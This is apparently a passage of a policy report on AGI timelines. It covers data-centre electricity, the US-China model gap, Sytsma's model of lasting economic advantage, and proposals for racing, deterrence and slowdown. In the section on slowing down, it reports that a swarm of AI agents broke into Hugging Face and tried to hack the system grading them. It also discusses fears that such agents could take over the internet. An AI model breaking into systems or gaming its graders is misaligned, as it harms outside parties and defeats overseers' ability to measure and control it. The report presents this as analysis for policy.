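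The forecast also leaves out technological breakthroughs, changes in the market and shortages of grid power. It therefore estimates how much electricity planned equipment would use if the grid could supply it, which may be more than data centres actually get.

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from about 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The Race to Power AI* (2026) in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine. In its short-term outlook, the EIA forecasts that total US electricity consumption will rise 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). For the longer term, the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) presents eleven scenarios, which the agency says are not predictions.

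*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a forecast from outside government, makes the boldest assumption about growth, that the power needed to train the largest models will keep rising exponentially. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, wrote it with Epoch AI.

| Forecast | What it covers | Assumed growth |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | US data centres to 2030 | About 22% a year, from expected equipment sales |
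| IEA | World data centres to 2030 | About 14% a year |
| EIA, short-term | All US electricity to 2027 | About 2% a year |
| EIA, long-term | US energy in eleven scenarios | Varies by scenario |
| EPRI | Largest AI training runs | Recent exponential growth continues |

Growth of 22% a year is exponential, but much slower than the recent growth of AI computing power. If AI compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and chips did 40% more work per watt each year, power demand would rise almost 1.8-fold a year, or about tenfold in four years. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, can already draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. Ten times that capacity, running at 70%, would use roughly 1,270 TWh a year by the end of 2030, about twice what Smith and colleagues project for all US data centres combined.

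Either the growth of compute slows well before 2030, or the official forecast of electricity demand is much too low. A utility that relies on the forecast is in effect assuming a slowdown, while an AI company planning for continued exponential growth needs far more electricity than the utility expects to sell it.

Other forecasts vary just as much. The America First Policy Institute reports that the Department of Energy found projections of added data-centre demand by 2030 ranging from roughly 35 to 108 gigawatts. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group (2025) cites forecasts that total American electricity demand will grow by between 16% and 105% by 2040, so anyone planning a reactor for that year has no reliable demand forecast to work from.

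### Can cheap power make up for worse chips?

Chinese AI chips use more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and uses 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 had the computing power of 1.11 million H100s in June and used 946 megawatts, so it had about 2.5 times as much computing power per megawatt.

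Comparisons of single systems give similar figures. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, found that Nvidia's equivalent system did 2.6 times as much computing per watt as Huawei's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* put the difference at 2.3 times. The gap may widen even though Huawei plans to use newer Ascend chips in Horinger's next building. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 in 2027 will do about three times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger in 2028.

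Cheap electricity cannot make up for this, because electricity is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre like Colossus 2 costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $7.6 billion a year over the five years that Smith and colleagues assume AI chips last. Running at 70% of peak, each gigawatt would use about 8.6 TWh a year including cooling. At an illustrative price of seven cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $600 million a year, or 7% of the total. The true share is a little higher, since the buildings last longer than the chips.

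Even free electricity would therefore cut the cost of computing by only about 7%. To match the American cost with free electricity, Huawei would have to build and equip its data centres for about 56% less per megawatt. Cheaper construction and avoiding Nvidia's profit margin might provide some of that saving. Epoch AI's figures do not show how much, because they give almost the same cost per megawatt for both sites and so probably do not reflect what Huawei pays.

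China's advantage is more in how much electricity it can supply than in the price. To match the computing power Colossus 2 had in June with hardware like Horinger's, China would need about 1.5 million Ascend chips and 2.3 gigawatts of IT power. Cooling would bring the total to about 3.3 gigawatts, less than 1% of the generating capacity China added in the year to October. Getting 1.5 million chips would be much harder, since Horinger has only about 112,000.

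If China had enough chips, it would have the electricity to tolerate inefficient ones for a long time. Matching the computing power of all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, with chips 2.5 times less efficient, would take about 310 TWh a year, or 3% of what China generated in 2025. Export controls that limit how many chips China gets therefore hurt it more than controls that only make its chips less efficient.

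The same arithmetic explains why American companies pay extra to get power quickly. A one-gigawatt site that paid twice the normal price for electricity for five years would spend an extra $3 billion, while leaving its chips idle for one year would waste $7.6 billion. Expensive gas turbines are therefore worth it if they bring the site into use a year sooner, and they are worth even more to a company that expects the next two years to determine who builds AGI.

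### Local opposition and sites abroad

Data centres became an issue in the November midterm elections, as voters worried about electricity bills, water and the environment. Beijing Review describes this real problem with some satisfaction. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a former congressman argues that persuading people to live near nuclear plants was hard enough when the power lit their homes, and will be harder when they believe it is for a technology meant to take their jobs.

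According to a headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!, lawsuits now claim that moratoria on new data centres are unconstitutional. In April 2026 the NAACP and two environmental law groups sued over the turbines at Southaven that power data centres. Cleanview counted 59 of these turbines in satellite images in mid-May. Mississippi's regulator exempts trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, but opponents argue that federal law treats them as stationary. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

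The quickest source of power is therefore also legally vulnerable. A six-month court order would seriously harm a company racing for AGI in 2028 but would do very little damage to a country preparing for 2040. Slow projects are vulnerable for a different reason. A transmission line crosses many communities and takes many years to complete, so opponents have far more chances to stop it.

Some developers try to avoid the grid altogether. Those behind the largest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run their own power supply, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). That should ease fears about household electricity bills, but people living near the gas plants are still exposed to the pollution.

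Companies can also build abroad. OpenAI's Stargate project includes a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, inside a planned five-gigawatt campus, according to Epoch AI. Building where power is plentiful lets American companies use chips that would otherwise sit idle waiting for power in the United States. But the host government could seize those chips in a crisis or demand favours for protecting them. Whether that risk is worthwhile depends partly on the AI timeline. If AGI arrives in 2028, only sites already well under way will help, and a host country would gain bargaining power over the United States just when computing matters most. If it arrives in 2040, the United States has time to expand its own grid and can use foreign sites as a supplement. So far, companies mostly prefer North America, which accounts for 80% of the power in the projects that Uptime Intelligence identified in 2025.

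### Which investments keep their value

The chips in a data centre lose value fastest. A chip bought in 2027 would probably be obsolete by 2032, so a country expecting AGI in 2040 would have to replace it two or three times. A power line built in 2032 would still be useful in 2040, and anyone could use it.

Energy investments therefore keep their value best when they connect to the grid and can serve other customers. Smith and colleagues calculate from the grid reliability organisation's forecast that data centres will account for only a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Factories, vehicles and heating could absorb some of the supply that AI did not need. But the forecast implies that demand from outside data centres will grow by about 3.6% a year, well above the roughly 2% a year that the EIA expects for all demand in 2026 and 2027, so a utility should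 not count on all of that growth.

Transmission lines and substations are the safest investment if AI arrives later than expected. Solar farms and batteries on the grid are also fairly safe. A new reactor can run for sixty years or more, so it would still be running even if AGI came decades late. But it is so expensive to build that it needs a buyer willing to pay for its power over decades, and an AI company that might not exist in 2040 can't reliably guarantee those payments. Restarting a closed reactor is less risky because most of the plant is already paid for.

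Gas plants that serve a single data centre are the most likely to be stranded. In mid-2026 Colossus 2 had no electricity from the grid and only a small gas pipeline. That year its owner agreed to buy turbines for about $2 billion and committed another $925 million to turbines through 2029. Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Memphis sites, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left and nobody replaced it, the turbines would lose their main purpose. Their owner could move or resell the mobile ones, or try to sell power from Southaven, which still has high-voltage lines from an old power station.

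Suppliers share the risk. Solaris, which rents out most of the turbines at Southaven, has 67% of its order book with the customer there. A collapse in demand for AI would probably hit many such customers at once and flood the market with used turbines, so resale values would be lowest when owners most needed to sell.

Households could also pay for overbuilding. The Power Bill estimates that only 50 to 60 of the 85 to 90 gigawatts that data centres have requested in signed agreements will materialise by 2030. If utilities build for all of it, they may spread the cost of the unused plants across everyone's bills. According to the University of Houston, many utilities now require large data centres to supply their own power or sign firm contracts before they connect. This protects households but pushes companies towards the off-grid gas plants that are hardest to reuse.

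Some overbuilding is still sensible, because power plants cost much less than the chips they power. Suppose, for illustration, that a gas plant costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt. A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power needs 1.4 gigawatts at its peak, so its plant costs $3.5 billion, less than a tenth of what the data centre costs. Building a quarter more capacity than forecast would add about $0.9 billion. A shortage of a quarter of the power would idle chips and buildings worth about $1.9 billion a year.

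If such a shortage lasted one year and the spare capacity had no other use, the extra spending would pay off only if the chance of a shortage was above about 46%. If the plant was on the grid and could recover half its cost from other customers, a 23% chance would be enough. A government that is unsure when AGI will arrive can lower that threshold further by approving sites and ordering transformers early, and delaying the most expensive construction until demand is clearer.

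## Whether arriving first gives a lasting advantage

More chips and faster access to electricity can help a country build AGI first, but the value of being first depends on how long the lead lasts. If rivals catch up in seven months, the winner has AGI to itself for seven months, whether it arrives in 2028 or 2040. If the lead grows by itself, whichever country leads when AGI arrives may stay ahead for good, so the arrival date matters much more.

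Chinese models have trailed American ones by less than a year for most of the time since 2023, so the American lead seems to be neither growing nor disappearing. AI that does AI research could change this.

### How a lead could feed on itself

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, builds a mathematical model of whether an early lead in AI lasts. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead makes it richer, its wealth extends the lead, and nothing its rival can realistically do restores the balance in time to matter. The definition depends on whether the lead is growing rather than on its size.

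The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. Better AI is easier to put to use. Use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. If hardware is plentiful, two equations decide whether the lead lasts. With x for the gap in quality and z for the gap in use (both as logarithms),

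yearly change in x = a·x + b·z

yearly change in z = c·x − d·z

- a is the effect of the quality gap on itself. It is negative if the follower copies faster than the leader pulls away, and positive if the leader's better AI speeds up its research enough to outrun copying.
- b is how much the leader learns from using AI more widely.
- c is how much better AI increases its use.
- d is how fast the follower catches up in use.

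The lead fades only if a is negative and its size multiplied by d is greater than b × c. A leader can therefore dominate through self-improving AI, which makes the value of a positive, or through a strong loop between using AI and improving it. Sytsma finds that when hardware is scarce, a leader can also dominate by spending its extra income on chips that the follower cannot afford.

### One lead that fades and one that grows

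Sytsma gives values for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", advantages in AI wear off quickly (a = −0.25, b = 0.05, c = 0.1, d = 0.25). The follower catches up because the size of a × d, 0.0625, is far greater than b × c, 0.005. In the "intelligence explosion", all four values are 0.1, and the gap grows because a is positive.

Suppose that in both futures a six-month head start leaves the leader with 65% more income per person. The table shows the leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, calculated from the two equations alone.

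| Years after the head start | Scaling wall | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 1.01 | About 1,400 |

Limited hardware would close the gap a little faster in the first future and make no difference in the second. Even in the intelligence explosion, the leader is only two and a half times as rich after five years, and almost all of the divergence comes in the second decade. That is much slower than in Aschenbrenner's account, where the leader gains military dominance within months.

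Another of Sytsma's examples leads to dominance without self-improving AI. Advantages in quality and use would each fade by about 20% a year if left alone, but b and c are both 0.9, and their product, 0.81, far exceeds 0.04, the product of the two fade rates. Nobody has measured b or c for AGI, however, and Sytsma concedes that such values have no empirical precedent.

### How far to trust the simulations

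Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about 21% of the runs. In 51%, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader ended only about 30% richer on average.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let the parameter *a* vary from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value guarantees a growing gap. About five-eighths of the draws, or 2,500 runs, should have had a positive value. A range centred on zero would have produced many more cases of catching up.

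Roughly 78% of the runs with self-improving AI (those with a positive a) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the runs without it. Of the 2,024 runs that reached that gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI.

The lead faded in about a fifth of the model's runs whether the leader started three months or 24 months ahead. A longer head start did give the winners a larger lead. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62%. In this model, extra months of lead are valuable mainly if the lead would have grown anyway.

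The top of the range for *a* comes from a rough calculation. AI software currently doubles in efficiency every six months, a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, but only for the leader. Half of the extra progress counts towards the quality of AI, and a quarter of that never reaches the follower. The top value is therefore 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53. By assuming that a quarter never reaches the follower, Sytsma assumes much of what the model is supposed to be used to investigate.

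The calculation also mixes up two kinds of advantage. It estimates *a* as a fixed amount of extra progress each year, but the equations multiply *a* by the existing gap, so a leader that is further ahead also pulls away faster. The two methods give the same result only when the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point the model exaggerates the leader's advantage, so the largest gaps should not be taken literally.

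Sytsma also acknowledges simplifying by assuming that AGI replaces human workers perfectly, works reliably and stays under control, and that the follower forms no alliances. If followers put more effort into copying as they fell further behind, the gap could stop growing, but only once it was very large.

In Sytsma's model, once the leader is five times as rich as the follower, the follower can restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and research. Moderately strong restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of those with it. This suggests that a follower might have years to respond to a lead built on investment, but would have to respond to one built on self-improving AI before it looked alarming.

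### Turning AI into wealth and force

Sytsma measures income and leaves open whether a richer country could coerce its rival. American output per person is already roughly six times China's at market exchange rates, yet China is still a superpower.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect the balance of power. It proposes five mechanisms:

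- Economic growth and productive capacity. This is closest to Sytsma's model. It is also slow, because a country needs factories and electricity to make what its AI designs.
- Influence over the global information environment. A country whose AI answers much of the world's questions could shape what people believe. Free Chinese models make it harder for the United States to hold such a position alone.
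- New military capabilities. These would probably come soonest in cyber operations.
- Large-scale misalignment or loss of control. The country that builds AGI first may also be the first to lose control of it.
- Downstream political effects. Mass unemployment, for example, could divide the country that adopts AGI fastest.

The last two could weaken the leader, so being first does not guarantee a gain in power. Even a country that avoids them has to turn what its AI can do into wealth, force or influence. CNAS stresses that this conversion will sometimes fail, and that AGI must do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. For example, an AGI's design for a better missile does not help an army that cannot get the parts to build it.

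CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. That advice makes sense only if the second country can still catch up. That country might not know it was second, though, because AGI may arrive gradually and out of sight.

### How many months behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between American and Chinese models by giving both the same tests. They find the earliest American model that did as well as a new Chinese one, then count the months between the two releases. Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

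More recent estimates of the gap are mostly between four and eight months. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to NDTV. For most of 2025, the institute had estimated six to ten months.

Estimates of the size of a lead, and of whether it is growing, depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran DeepSeek V4 on nine tests in five fields, two of them with questions that developers could not have seen, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI's results show the gap widening over time, while results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis show it roughly steady. The Decoder, which reports both, suspects CAISI of having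 a political agenda.

The size of a country's lead in AI depends heavily on which skill is measured, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 tests that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It did much worse at hacking, which is among the skills an intelligence agency would want most, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never hijacked the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

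The gap between American and Chinese models may have grown this autumn. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), notes that Artificial Analysis no longer ranks any Chinese model in its top ten. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific work and more private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the old tests. So some of the apparent change is an existing weakness that the old tests missed.

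### What speeds up copying and what slows it

A follower can catch up through its own work or by borrowing the leader's. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the two. China's home-grown ability comes from its own chips, data and researchers. The borrowed part comes from smuggled chips, espionage, researchers returning from the United States, distillation, and the use of American models to help with the work. Borrowing can bring a follower close to the leader, but the follower needs strong research of its own to overtake it.

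Distillation is the method American companies can most easily obstruct. Chinese developers rely on it in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with stronger safeguards.

The safeguards seem to be working. Z.AI, a Beijing company, missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of them, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new American rule on renting chips abroad could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That would make its best available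 model about three months older on average.

These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies have other ways to improve. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design that the company says matches models about three or four times its size. The next year should give better evidence of how much Chinese progress depends on borrowing. If progress slows sharply while the safeguards hold, much of it depended on borrowing.

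Chinese scholars object to how Americans describe distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls it a widely accepted technique that Washington has recast as a security threat. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that borrowing also goes both ways, since prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

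Distillation can pass on only the abilities that appear in a model's answers. The two institutes tested American models with their cyber safeguards switched off, but customers use versions with the safeguards on. A company that trains on those versions' answers will get few examples of successful attacks. This may be why Kimi K3 did so badly, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible cause. If so, some of the most dangerous abilities are among the hardest to copy through distillation.

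Secrecy slows distillation further. Suppose an American company uses its best model internally for six months before selling access, while a Chinese company releases its own immediately. If their public releases were seven months apart, the actual gap would be 13 months, and the Chinese company would have no outputs to copy for the first six.

A spy who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, gets the whole model at once, even if nobody outside the company has used it. Published papers and researchers who change jobs spread ideas more slowly, but they help a rival build its next model as well as copy an existing one.

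A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. With a seventh of the leader's compute, it could run about a seventh as many AI researchers. AI Futures' model of research implies that a sevenfold advantage in talent speeds up progress about 2.5-fold. While the leader made 12 months of progress, the thief would make fewer than five, leaving it about seven months behind after a year unless it stole again. Having more researchers may by itself speed up progress less than this, but the leader could also run more experiments.

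### When AI does the research

A seven-month lead can amount to more generations of AI when AI is improving faster. Suppose AI does the research, and each generation takes half as long to develop as the one before, so that four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The leader finishes the fourth after 22.5 months. By then, a follower seven months behind on the same schedule has finished only the first and is working on the second. If every generation took a year, a seven-month lag would never put the follower more than one generation behind.

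The follower in this example reaches the fourth generation seven months after the leader. If progress then levels off, the two end up equal. The lead becomes permanent only if the leader does something irreversible in those seven months, such as disabling its rival's data centres, or if the follower's research never speeds up as much as the leader's. That could happen because the follower has fewer chips or because the leader stops sharing its best models.

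There are early signs that a lead of the same length now represents more progress. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, which would mean that each month of lead contains about twice as much progress. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, but that this gap amounted to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

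祁 suspects that self-improvement is one reason the Americans have pulled ahead. That is plausible, but the new tests and the obstacles to distillation could explain much of the change. Better evidence would be a gap that kept growing on the same tests between companies with similar access to chips.

Self-improvement also helps people outside the company that achieves it. For example, a Chinese engineer who can use an American coding agent works faster. An AI company that sells its best research tools to everyone gives away part of its advantage, while one that keeps them to itself loses revenue it could have spent on chips. A company that expected a rapid takeoff would be more willing to accept that loss.

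### What delay does to the lead

Delay gives rivals more time to learn, but it can also give the leader more chips to use when self-improvement begins. Whether it helps the leader overall depends on how long it lasts and whose compute grows faster.

Suppose American compute, now about seven times China's, grows 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2030, while China's grows 1.5-fold. After that, money and electricity limit American growth to 1.3-fold a year, while China doubles its compute annually with its own chips. The last column uses AI Futures' model of research and assumes that both countries have equally good AI.

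| Self-improvement begins at the end of | American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Speed of American research relative to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7 | 2.5 times |
| 2028 | 19 | 4 times |
| 2030 | 54 | 6.4 times |
| 2035 | 6.3 | 2.4 times |
| 2040 | 0.7 | 0.9 times |

In this example, a delay of four years strengthens the American position, and a delay of 14 years reverses it. The peak in the American lead around 2030 depends on China being unable to get more chips. If Chinese compute grew as fast as American compute until the end of 2030, perhaps because Washington resumed large chip sales to China, the American lead would still be seven to one then, and the two countries would be level by mid-2035.

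The reason for the delay also matters. If AGI is late because AI turns out to be bad at research, self-improvement will probably be weak, and the future will look more like Sytsma's scaling wall. If it is late because everyone missed a simple idea, whoever finds that idea in 2038 could improve their AI very quickly with the chips already available. But a simple idea is easy to steal or rediscover, and by then many countries might have enough chips to use it.

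Delay also gives China time to develop for itself the abilities it now copies from American companies. Today, stronger safeguards at two of those companies can help set back a Chinese flagship model. After another decade of training its own researchers and making its own chips, China would lose much less if those companies cut it off, and it might have made discoveries that Americans wanted to copy.

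## Racing, restraint and the risk of war under short and long timelines

A country that leads in AI can use its lead to get further ahead, or it can slow down and make its systems safer. People who expect AGI within a few years disagree sharply about which is wiser. AI timelines also affect the risk of war, because a country that expects to fall far behind has a reason to fight before that happens.

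### Five proposals and the dates they need

| Proposal | Time before it works | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If AGI arrives in 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government crash programme | Months to merge projects, years to build new sites | Only a merger could help | New construction could help |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Months for basic steps, probably years against a determined state | Partial protection at best | Enough time to do it well |
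| Threatening to sabotage a rival's project | Some means exist now | Possible if the project is visible | Harder if many groups can build AGI |
| Negotiated limit | Probably years, if inspectors must check it | Only simple rules | Enough time for real inspection |
| Slowing down while keeping a lead | Months | The United States has a lead to spend | It may not have one |

The usual model for a crash programme is the Manhattan Project. The US Army took charge of it in the summer of 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. An AI project that began in January 2027 and took equally long would finish at the end of 2029, too late if the shortest timelines are right.

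Merging existing companies would be faster. On AI Futures' figures, a project with every American AI chip would have roughly four to five times as much compute as the leading American company. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the extra compute is equivalent to six or seven months of progress. The gain would disappear if the companies needed that long to combine their staff and software. Taking every chip would also shut down the services that pay for new chips. A crash programme would be hard to hide, so it might persuade China to start its own.

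Protecting model weights is more urgent under short timelines. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or algorithms overnight, and cites 2024 RAND research which found that AI companies were not on course to keep out a hostile state. Companies would probably need government help, and it has to come before they train the model worth stealing, so for AGI in 2028 it has to come in 2027. If AGI arrives in 2038, a model stolen in 2028 will be long out of date by then, though stolen research methods might still be useful.

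### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of protection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a country that sees its rival close to superintelligence to sabotage the rival's project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with physical attacks on data centres. If both countries expect this, neither has much reason to try to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

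The threat works only if each country can see the other's project, damage it and do so in time. A project that needs an enormous new data centre gives years of warning, but a software breakthrough in existing data centres might give only weeks. By 2038, better algorithms might let many groups build AGI with ordinary amounts of compute, which would leave a saboteur with too many targets. MAIM therefore suits a future in which AGI is fairly near but still needs a few huge, visible sites.

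*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has one clear advantage over racing because it slows both sides. But the paper warns that AI projects may become so well protected that cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, leaving missile strikes as the only threat countries could make, which would be dangerously unstable. Protecting model weights can add to this problem, because some of the measures that keep spies out also keep saboteurs out. However, a company that guards its weights closely can still be open to sabotage, for example if it depends on an exposed power line.

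In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Karl Mueller lists three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects: make an attack unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Retaliation is hard to threaten when nobody can tell who carried out an attack. Large training runs also fail on their own, so under MAIM a government might mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage.

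### What a treaty could cover in time

Two other contributors to the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, think traditional arms control would work poorly for AI. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that inspectors can identify, but the same AI model can run a warehouse or plan an air campaign. To check what a rival does with AI, inspectors would need to see many of its military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel with rules that make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from large markets.

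Such a cartel would make it easier to limit military uses. But it would do little to stop a company from building an AGI it could not control, because that AGI might begin as a civilian product.

Arms control agreements can take years to reach. Talks on the first treaty to limit nuclear tests opened in Geneva in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963. They settled the final text in less than two weeks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened all of them. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left underground tests out and banned only tests that each side could detect from a distance. An AI agreement before 2028 would probably need the same kind of compromise. Governments could, for example, count large data centres but leave algorithms unrestricted.

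### Slowing down within the lead

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that during the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

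The plan has three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

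In step two, competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in Lawfare in June, after Anthropic suggested that the world should have the option of a coordinated pause.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from such weak models. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. His case for slowing down now depends on a fairly short timeline. If critical capabilities were not due until 2038, a slowdown today could be too early, as he thinks it would have been in 2023.

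Amodei wants "an extra year or two", which is more time than he thinks is available. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?*, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead has averaged about seven months. To gain more time, the United States would need China to slow down too, or a larger lead. This helps explain why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, combines talks with China and strict export controls. The November essay also proposes a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

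### How the same forecast supports opposite advice

Supporters of racing say that if AGI is two years away, the United States has no time to negotiate and must not give up any of its lead over China. They argue that slowing down would not remove the danger of uncontrolled AI, because a Chinese project would run the same risk a few months later. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applies this argument even to a partial slowdown. Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in the RAND and Perry World House collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when neither country knows what the other has, and that a fast and open race would shorten it.

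Supporters of agreement also say AGI may be two years away, but they worry that nobody yet knows how to control it. If it were decades away, there would be far less reason to hurry to reach an agreement. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

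The positions on racing and restraint partly overlap. For example, Anthropic says the 12-to-24-month lead it wants would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

The two sides differ most on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Suppose the chance is r at full speed and s after a slowdown. Slowing down also raises the chance that China takes the lead by d, and a Chinese lead is k times as bad as losing control. Slowing down is then better if

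r − s > k × d

Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 2% can gain at most two percentage points from caution. If a Chinese lead would be half as bad as losing control, a slowdown that made such a lead five points more likely would not be worthwhile. By the same weighting, someone who thinks caution could cut the risk from 40% to 20% should slow down even if that made a Chinese lead 30 points more likely. The calculation assumes that a Chinese project would be equally careful. If it were less careful, losing the lead would bring back much of the risk that the slowdown had removed, as Amodei argues.

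No measurement can determine r. Amodei believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

Verification is the second point of disagreement. If inspectors need four years to prepare and AGI arrives in two, they could not verify a detailed treaty in time for it to help. Supporters of racing conclude from this that talks are pointless, while supporters of an agreement conclude that preparation should already have begun and that crude rules are better than none. The third disagreement, about the size of the American lead, can be examined with numbers.

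### What safety costs the leader

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that ordinary safety rules would reduce the United States' advantage by only 1% or 2%. It considers laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most such laws and bills would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could attack critical infrastructure or help cause mass casualties.

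Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar tests on annual budgets that the essay estimates at $5 million and $15 million. It budgets $25 million for OpenAI to do the same. It projected that GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies thought that delay and complexity would make the true figure ten times higher, or 1%. The next round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%. If the United States could train a model ten times as large as China's best without any of these rules, it could train one 9.8 times as large with all of them.

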